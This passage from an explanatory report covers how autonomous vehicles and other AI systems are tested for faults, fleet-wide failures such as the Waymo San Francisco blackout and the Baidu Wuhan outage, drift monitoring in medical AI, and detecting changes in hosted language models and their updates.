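| Lost network | Switch off the modem | The vehicle finishes the trip or parks without help | The vehicle waits in the lane for an answer |
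| Frozen computer | Halt the main driving program | A second computer takes over | The vehicle repeats its last command |

Partial faults are often harder to detect than complete ones. A camera that sends nothing is obviously broken, but if it keeps sending its last image, software that doesn't compare frames will treat it as working. Engineers use a watchdog to detect frozen computers. The main computer sends a short signal many times a second, and a backup takes control when the signals stop. A taxi at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m if the backup waits a tenth of a second before taking control, and 28 m if it waits two seconds.

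Engineers call a controlled reduction in performance "graceful degradation". To be safe, the reduction has to match what the remaining equipment can do. Suppose that without its lidar the taxi detects pedestrians at night only within 20 m. On wet asphalt it can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 38 km/h or less, so slowing from 50 to 45 km/h isn't enough.

Switching to spare hardware disturbs the passenger least, but the benefit depends on the main and spare units failing independently. Suppose each of two computers has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing during a day's driving. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If 5% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as overheating or a software bug, the chance of losing both rises to about 50 in a million. A tester who switches off one computer at a time will never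 find such a cause. To find it, the tester has to heat the compartment or install a faulty update.

When nothing else works, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state where it waits for help. SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, allows the vehicle to stop in its current lane or to leave traffic first. Two manufacturers can therefore both report that their vehicles reached a minimal risk condition after every fault, even if one's vehicles park at the kerb and the other's stop in the middle lane.

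### What published experiments have found

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit that adds faults to recorded sensor data. It has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity. The routines cover hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, and combinations of these. The toolkit labels every altered frame, so a developer can check whether a monitor identifies the right fault. Possenti and colleagues point out that public datasets of difficult driving mostly concern weather and contain few internal faults. They illustrate the toolkit with examples but don't measure how a driving system copes with the faults.

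Testers need a closed-loop simulator or a real vehicle to find out whether a fault leads to a crash. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests on a bench where the driving software runs on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry. A simulator supplies the camera images and carries out the software's commands. The table gives the share of simulated drives the vehicle completed when some camera frames went missing.

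| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

A tester who tried only the first manoeuvre would conclude that the vehicle can lose a tenth of its images with little harm. In other runs, the researchers flipped single bits in the processor. Errors in the control software, which steers and brakes, did the most damage, and errors in perception did the least. Yuan and Kurdahi explain that control errors act directly on the vehicle. A perception error is probably also more likely to disappear when the next image arrives.

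The pattern of the losses could matter as much as their number. The cameras on the bench deliver ten frames a second, so a 10% loss spread evenly removes one frame a second. If the same 10% were lost in a single block each minute, the vehicle would have no new images for six seconds, in which it would travel 83 m at 50 km/h. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues can schedule losses in such blocks.

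*FaultGene* is a language model that writes fault tests for the bench. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts the preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. A campaign of 1,000 runs would still take 203 hours, down from 440, because the runs themselves are no faster. The generated tests ranked the three manoeuvres in nearly the same order as handwritten tests, but they were milder where it mattered most. With 10% of frames lost, the vehicle completed 62% of the generated overtaking drives and 55% of the handwritten ones. The generated tests are therefore good enough for finding weak points but not for setting a pass mark. The results also cover only the fall in performance, not the time to recover or how safely the unsuccessful drives ended.

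### Measuring the loss and the danger

The area measure of lost performance, L, works for a fleet as well as for one vehicle. Suppose a power cut reduces a taxi service to 20% of normal for two hours, after which it recovers evenly over four. During the first two hours the shortfall is 0.8, and during the recovery it averages 0.4, so

L = 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.2 hours of full service.

Two fleets can lose the same number of taxi-hours but create very different amounts of danger. Suppose each has 100 taxis, of which 80 stop and then return to work as described, so each fleet loses 320 taxi-hours. In the first fleet, every stopped taxi reaches a parking space within a minute, so together they block traffic lanes for at most 80 minutes. In the second, every stopped taxi stays in its lane until it resumes work, so together they block lanes for 19,200 minutes.

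A resilience test therefore needs to measure at least the service lost and the time vehicles spend stopped in traffic. An average stoppage time doesn't show how long the worst obstruction lasted, so the tester should also report the longest one and where it happened, such as on a side street or outside a fire station.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog. The company had introduced these checks as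 a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) a more detailed account in a 30 January filing. Some signals had failed by noon, but for hours the fleet had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

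According to the filing, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of about two per vehicle. Several accounts, including one from the city's transportation authority, misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. After more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it.

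The 96% figure counts a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop alike. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic, according to the transportation authority, SFCTA, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many lane-minutes were blocked. The hours of lost service would be a poor substitute, because most of them came after Waymo had closed the service, when the streets were clearing, while much of the reported obstruction came earlier.

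SFCTA says that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a vehicle was blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). The chief executive wrote later that evening that crews had cleared the reported locations before 7 p.m. Waymo's filing mentions only two vehicles that emergency crews had to move themselves, and doesn't assess how the stops affected those crews.

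### How a small surge becomes a long queue

Remote assistance can fail quickly when requests surge. Suppose staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 300, but a blackout raises the number to 1,500. The backlog then grows by 900 an hour. After half an hour, 450 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait 45 minutes. If requests then return to normal, clearing the backlog takes another hour and a half. If the surge instead lasts 55 minutes, the time between the start of Waymo's surge and the suspension, the backlog reaches 825.

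In a real queue, however, a waiting vehicle makes no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, but it may block other vehicles, which then need help too. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Remote staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the software treats each vehicle as a separate case.

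In the invented example, doubling the staff would still leave 150 requests waiting after half an hour, while reducing the surge to 500 requests an hour would prevent a queue. Waymo's main changes after the power cut follow the second approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so vehicles there make fewer requests at dark signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, as saying at the hearing that in some cases the vehicles "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also added an alert that goes off when such requests suddenly increase. In the example, 75 requests would be waiting if the alert went off after five minutes.

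The new instruction removes a safeguard, since Waymo introduced the confirmation checks to keep vehicles from entering a junction when they shouldn't. Without a check, the vehicle has to judge for itself when to cross, among drivers who may not stop. A test of the update should therefore count unsafe crossings as well as delays. The update applies only to dark signals, so it can't help with a surge that starts some other way, such as the flooded streets of November 2026.

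### Vehicles that fail together

A test of one Waymo vehicle at one dark junction would very probably have succeeded, as thousands of crossings did that day. The failure appeared only when hundreds of vehicles with the same software needed the same remote staff at once.

Planning based on single vehicles can badly underestimate the help needed in this situation. Suppose each of 800 taxis has a 1% chance of needing help in any ten minutes. On average, eight will ask for help, and if their problems are independent, more than 20 will ask in fewer than one in 10,000 such periods. Staff who can help 20 vehicles at once therefore seem sufficient. But if a blackout raises each taxi's chance to 30%, about 240 will need help in the same ten minutes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Spare vehicles don't protect against it, just as a spare computer doesn't protect against a bug it shares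 with the main one.

The causes can extend beyond the software. San Francisco's power cut also affected Waymo's buildings, so the company had begun to recall vehicles to its depot at about 3 p.m. Its phone line for emergency services became overloaded at the same time. Dispatchers called the line 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

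Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had a comparable failure without a power cut. At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, more than 100 of its Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. Police attributed this to a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A screen in one vehicle showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Some vehicles stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Their passengers could open the doors but were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

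A column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific cause. It says the vehicles lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were, and some drivers behind them couldn't avoid a collision. The column names no source for this, so the explanation is uncertain. If it is right, the fallback worked as designed in every vehicle and still left the fleet scattered across main roads. Switching off one moving taxi's modem on a test track would have revealed this weakness.

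Baidu suspended the service the next day. By 3 August, about four months after the failure, it was running again in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Waymo's service was back within about a day. The difference is weak evidence of which vehicles recover better, because it also reflects decisions about when to let them back on the road. A tester should therefore measure separately how long it takes to clear the road and to restore the service.

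### Whether stopping is safe

A stopped vehicle can't run into anybody, and a person can then look at the problem. This argument for stopping is weakest when hundreds of vehicles stop together. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman called the San Francisco stalls an "operational management failure". He said it is normal for a vehicle to stop when uncertain, but a problem when thousands do so at once.

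Emergency services object mainly to the work that stopped vehicles create for them. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said crews were becoming "default roadside assistance", which she considered untenable. Firefighters can ask Waymo to move a vehicle remotely, but the fire department's deputy chief said that they can't always get through and that the remote staff sometimes can't move it. According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, Waymo replied that it had given crews the ability to move vehicles by hand because they asked for it, but that it wanted them to use this as little as possible.

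The two sides agree that crews shouldn't have to do this job, but disagree about how much support Waymo must provide instead. Waymo told the hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, and that it could add more when demand rose, but didn't say how many. Myrna Melgar, a city supervisor, told KQED that the company's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

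Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, draws the opposite conclusion. In *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, he told CBS News that the vehicles could have pulled over without a mobile signal, and blamed regulators for requiring a connection. His account of the cause is doubtful, because Waymo attributes the long waits to the number of requests in its filing and doesn't mention a lost signal. His recommendation is still sensible, because a vehicle that can reach the kerb by itself depends less on a network and a call centre that may fail in the same disaster.

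A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would similarly require a vehicle's own system to control it sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to the column on the Wuhan outage. Even then, a vehicle at the front of a queue in a gridlocked junction may be unable to reach a kerb, so remote help and recovery crews remain necessary.

### Testing the whole fleet

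In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. A company can't stage an earthquake with 800 taxis on public roads, but it can connect 800 simulated taxis to its real remote staff. It could run the drill unannounced on an ordinary Saturday. The drill could switch off a third of the traffic signals, then cut the mobile network in some districts and close one call centre. The simulated taxis should be able to block one another, or the drill would leave out much of the gridlock.

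Real dispatchers could call the emergency line during the drill. Since July 2026, California law has required operators to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds, which gives these calls a pass mark. For the rest of the drill, the company could report the longest wait for an answer, the total lane-minutes blocked and the time until the last lane was clear.

California's regulators have so far asked for less. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. San Diego's transit agency had already objected to Waymo's expansion, partly because stalled vehicles might block its buses and trolleys as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved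 the expansion on 14 August. Staff judged whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements, and left the Department of Motor Vehicles to judge whether the vehicles can operate safely on public roads.

San Francisco's mayor had asked the state for stricter standards a month earlier. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he made the request after gridlock involving Waymo vehicles on the Fourth of July, and wanted the standards to cover major events as well as emergencies. A crowd leaving a fireworks display is easier to predict than a substation fire, so a company can rehearse for it with the expected traffic and road closures, then compare the drill with what happens at the event.

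## Watching for change after release

A fleet drill shows how a company copes on that day. Over the following months, the roads, traffic and software will change, making all pre-release test results less relevant. Engineers call the gradual build-up of these changes drift. To detect it, an operator has to keep measuring the system while people use it.

### How a released system goes out of date

Let X be an input, such as a camera image, and Y the correct answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies changes by which probability involving X or Y has shifted.

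In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The scene looks different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

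In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with it look the same as before. During an epidemic, more chest X-rays show pneumonia, though the pneumonia itself looks the same on each image. Suppose 5% of the patients a model learned from had pneumonia, and the share rises to 20%. The odds of pneumonia before seeing the image rise from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. A patient whose risk the model puts at 10% therefore has a true risk of about 35%.

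In concept drift, P(Y | X) itself changes. If a city bans right turns on red, its junctions look the same to the taxi's cameras, but the correct action is different. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that was trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before there was a vaccine, and would dangerously overestimate the risk for vaccinated patients.

The type of change determines the remedy. Engineers can correct for label shift by adjusting the model's predicted risks to the new frequency, while concept drift usually requires new labelled examples and retraining. According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, Roschewitz and colleagues showed that mistaking covariate shift for a change in disease frequency can lead to an adjustment that worsens a model's calibration.

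A system can also change because its supplier changes it. A company that rents a language model over the internet may start getting different answers even though its own software and its customers' questions have stayed the same. The supplier may have updated the model, its instructions or the servers that run it, possibly without telling the company.

### A monitoring routine

The operator first chooses reference data that represent the conditions in which the system passed its tests. Suppose 10% of the taxi's reference images show wet roads. The reference data should cover a whole year, or the monitor will report drift every winter.

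Next comes a statistic that compares recent inputs with the reference. The most common one in industry is the population stability index (PSI), according to *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026). The analyst sorts both sets of data into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (pₖ − bₖ) × ln(pₖ ÷ bₖ),

where bₖ is the share of the reference data in bin k and pₖ is the share of the recent data. If wet-road images rise from 10% to 30%, dry ones fall from 90% to 70%, and

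PSI = 0.2 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) + (−0.2) × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27.

The third step is to compare the result with a threshold. By convention, a PSI above 0.10 warrants attention and one above 0.25 triggers an alarm, so the taxi's monitor would trigger an alarm. Thresholds vary, though, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, counts a change above 0.2 as significant. With the limit at 0.25, a rise to 29% wet roads would not trigger an alarm.

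An alarm shows only that the inputs have changed, so the operator needs labelled spot checks to find out whether performance has changed too. For software that clears normal chest X-rays without a doctor, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images the software called normal. These checks have to be fairly large. If the software's miss rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a monthly sample of 300 images would contain about six misses instead of three, but even at the old rate, six or more would turn up by chance about one month in twelve.

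Finally, the operator has to decide how to respond. If performance has held up, the operator can update the reference data and carry on. If it has fallen in one condition, the operator can exclude that condition until engineers have retrained the system. A severe or unexplained fall justifies going back to an earlier version or switching the system off. The operator should write down in advance who may switch it off, because that is hard to settle during an emergency.

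### Weaknesses of the drift alarm

The customary PSI thresholds don't depend on the number of cases. According to *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring*, Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out how large the PSI gets by chance alone. With two bins and 20 images in each set, the PSI has to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so 0.27 could be due to chance. With 100,000 images in each set, even a rise in wet roads from 10% to 10.3%, which no passenger would notice, is significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), on credit scoring, reports Du Pisanie and Visagie's argument that analysts should ask instead whether a change is large enough to harm predictions.

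Rare conditions barely move the index. If snow goes from 0.1% of the taxi's images to 1%, a tenfold rise, the PSI is only 0.02. An operator who cares about snow should track its share separately.

A team that watches many inputs is more likely to get false alarms. If each of 22 independent inputs has a 5% chance of a false alarm per check, the chance of at least one is 68%. Statistical corrections can limit the share of alarms that are false, but they also cause the team to miss some small changes.

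Even a real change in the inputs may do no harm. If rainy trips rise from 10% to 30%, the PSI is again 0.27, but a taxi that did equally well in dry weather and rain would have the same overall success rate as before. The taxi described earlier, with success rates of 98% in dry weather and 84% in rain, would drop from 96.6% to 93.8% overall. Performance can also fall while the PSI stays at zero, for example if the share of rainy trips remains 10% but the rain gets heavier, or if the city changes its rule on right turns.

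Teams rarely have the data to set a threshold at the point where drift starts to reduce accuracy. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) points out that the reference data contain no drift by definition, so a team can't use them to tell how much drift is harmful. That project set a limit for its drift statistic in advance, then checked the limit against the model's results. Above the limit, performance was much less likely to stay within its normal range. Other teams can copy this check more safely than the limit, which applies only to that statistic.

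### When the correct answers arrive late

A drop in accuracy is the best evidence of harm, but measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which may take months to arrive. A hospital that predicts deaths within a year has to wait a year to check a prediction.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the effect of such delays on a mental-health model. The alarm went off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell more than 5% below its starting level. With immediate labels it went off soon after the decline began, and with a week's delay it went off several steps later. With a month's delay it never went off, though the delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps. In practice, mental-health outcomes may take a year to arrive, and a clinic would be using the failing model all that time. Alarms based on the inputs didn't solve this problem, because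 they went off occasionally from noise and were unrelated to the size of the drift.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, lists methods to use when labels arrive late, such as tracking the model's uncertainty or training a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Both may fail in the same new conditions that cause the first model's errors, as confidence scores do in fog.

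The model's output may also affect the labels. If a correct warning leads a nurse to treat a patient in time, the patient doesn't deteriorate and the warning looks false in the record. Retraining on such records would teach the model to stop warning about similar patients.

### What hospitals have found

Hospitals had evidence of drift well before the current generation of AI. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on intensive-care patients admitted from 2017 to 2019, after training it on data from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period.

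The pandemic brought a much faster change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts of a widely used sepsis model made by the company Epic. Between three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the rise came from cancelled operations, which left fewer healthy patients in the wards and would have raised the share to 14% even if the number of alerts had stayed the same. But the number of alerts also rose, by 43%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct, but the hospital's staff had no time to respond to them.

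More recent studies examine how to respond to drift. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used data from 143,049 patients in seven hospitals. According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, the study's system detected harmful changes without labels, and a model that it updated after each alarm did better during the pandemic than one left unchanged. The reported gain is 0.44 in AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. It is easier to believe that the updates helped than that they helped this much. The gain is implausibly large because a perfect model scores 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

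*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) measured how the performance of suicide risk models declines over time. A model that pooled all the historical data lost 5.1% of its score on average after two years and 12.1% after eight, compared with a new model. A method designed to handle drift lost 2.6% and 7.7%. A third method lost only 5.2% after eight years, but mainly because it was worse to begin with, so its small loss is misleading in the same way as the taxi's robustness ratio.

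In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) monitored AI systems in use by recording the model's version, inputs and output each time it ran, along with the patient's outcome where possible. They collected about 3.1 million records in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. In New York, a model that predicts whether patients will turn up for appointments performed worse during severe weather.

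Records from an intensive care unit in Bern revealed a fault in the model that staff at the bedside couldn't see. The model's estimate of a patient's risk fell as the latest laboratory results got older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A patient who went a day without a blood test therefore got a lower risk estimate. Doctors had also complained about early alarms, and the records confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. These alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who got worse, so the hospital stopped sending them. The trial covered only 212 patients, and it shows that logging can find faults, but not how common they are.

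Few hospitals monitor AI this closely. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring in radiology is often manual and reactive, relying on informal complaints or occasional audits.

On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, invited hospitals and manufacturers to describe how they detect and manage changes in the performance of AI-enabled devices (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that many of these devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency asked, among other things, what should trigger a closer investigation and how companies define a decline in performance. It took comments until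 1 December 2025 and stressed that the request was neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy. The request also treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, which would be a poor basis for a rule because each needs a different check.

### Whether ChatGPT got worse

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two of OpenAI's hosted language models. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

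In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the study's test were prime. They tried 500 numbers that weren't, and found that neither model was really checking, since the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime". The study had also marked GPT-4 down for adding text around its code, without testing whether the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had become less capable.

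The current version of the study includes both prime and composite numbers and reports a fall in accuracy from 84% in March to 51% in June. Guessing would produce about the June figure if half the numbers were prime. The March figure is hard to explain by pure guessing, unless the new set contains easy cases, such as even numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out of theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about ability, but as they also point out, a company that depends on the model needs to monitor its behaviour. If the company's software runs the model's code directly, an extra line of text breaks the software, however good the code is.

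### Faults that the supplier's own tests missed

Suppliers can also change a model's behaviour without meaning to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, until a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Engineers thought they had solved the underlying problem, so they removed an earlier workaround that had been hiding this fault.

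Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations hadn't detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would also be hard to detect in a test of 1,000 questions. It would affect about eight of them and lower the score by at most 0.8 points, while chance alone typically moves a score near 80% by more than a point. The faults also differed between types of server, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said it had since developed more sensitive evaluations and would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve customers.

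A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes. The company reduced the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for an hour, and told the model to keep its answers short. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The instruction passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

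### Checking a hosted model from outside

Customers can detect some changes without the supplier's help. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models at ten companies and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. These probabilities fluctuate between requests, so the researchers looked for shifts far outside each model's usual range. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $332 for repeating a small benchmark.

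Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were at companies that mainly host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. That is about 1.1 changes per model per year, compared with about 0.3 at OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and xAI together. The researchers found none on OpenAI's own service. A company that hosts an open model can compress it or change the servers, even though the original parameters are public. None of the companies the researchers contacted confirmed a change. The method doesn't show whether a change made the answers better or worse, and it worked on only 23% of the models they could reach through a popular gateway, because the rest don't provide probabilities.

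A newer method needs only the model's reply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for inputs on which the two most likely output tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the model can change which of the two it outputs, so these near ties, which also make answers vary between runs, are good for detecting changes. The researchers tried the method on 131 hosted models and found suitable inputs for most of them.

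*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares samples of short answers to a fixed set of prompts. When the researchers swapped the model, its version or the software running it, the monitor detected the change at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. They then followed one open model, Kimi K2, at several hosts in November 2025. The version run by its developer, Moonshot, never changed, while one other host set off an alarm at nearly every check. In December a third host, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed, which is valuable evidence because confirmed cases are so rare.

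These monitors would have been little help in detecting Anthropic's faults of spring 2026, because the faults did not affect the model that customers rent directly. People who use a finished product need to test the product itself with a fixed set of their own tasks.

### Testing an update before everyone gets it

Developers can catch many harmful updates before release by running a regression suite of old cases. Engineers add a case whenever they fix a failure, so after San Antonio a taxi company's suite should include flooded roads at several speed limits. The suite protects only against failures somebody has already seen, and engineers who tune the software until it passes may fit it to those cases.

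Silent running, also called shadow mode, tests a new version under current conditions. The old version stays in control while the new one receives the same inputs, and the software records what the new version would have done. Suppose two versions of an X-ray model agree on 9,700 of 10,000 images. Radiologists can find out which version is more accurate by reading only the 300 images on which the versions disagree, because the others add the same number of errors to both. Reading only those 300 won't reveal the errors the versions share. The method suits X-rays better than driving, where, as in replaying a log, the new version's actions can't affect what happens next. Similarly, an agent running silently can't issue a refund, so nobody sees how the customer would have replied.

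In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. Suppose a taxi fleet makes 10,000 trips a day and an update causes a failure on one trip in 1,000. If 1% of the fleet has the update, the company needs 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. By then, about three trips will have gone wrong, compared with 300 if every taxi had received the update on the first day. Companies that expand the release after two days without a failure get little of this protection. A month without rain also provides no evidence about how the update performs in rain. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first when it missed the faults of 2025. After the faults of 2026, it promised longer waiting periods and more gradual releases for changes that might make its models less capable.

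### How an average gain hides new failures

An update can raise the average score and still break things that used to work. In this invented example, a new version of the taxi's perception software is right in 920 of 1,000 test scenes, up from 900.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

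Suppose an update to a self-driving taxi lowers its error rate on 1,000 test scenes from 10% to 8%, fixing 50 errors but introducing 30 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the new errors negative flips and measures them as a share of all cases, here 3%. If the 50 repaired scenes show distant parked cars and the 30 new failures show pedestrians in the rain, the update has made the taxi more dangerous. The operator may also have taken precautions against the old failures that do not protect against the new ones.

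Negative flips are common in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% in some updates, and more flips when the average gain was small. The highest rates call for some caution because the study also scored summaries on a continuous scale, where even a slight drop in score counts as a flip. Updates can also reduce robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that a new version may still classify an image correctly but lose the old version's resistance to small, deliberate alterations of it.

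Some flips would occur even without an update. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, comparing two runs of the same version produces a negative flip rate of 9% (0.9 × 0.1). Testers should therefore measure how often the old version's results change between runs before attributing flips to the update. They should also decide in advance which cases must never flip, such as a pedestrian in the taxi's path, and reject an update that reliably fails one of them, regardless of its average score.
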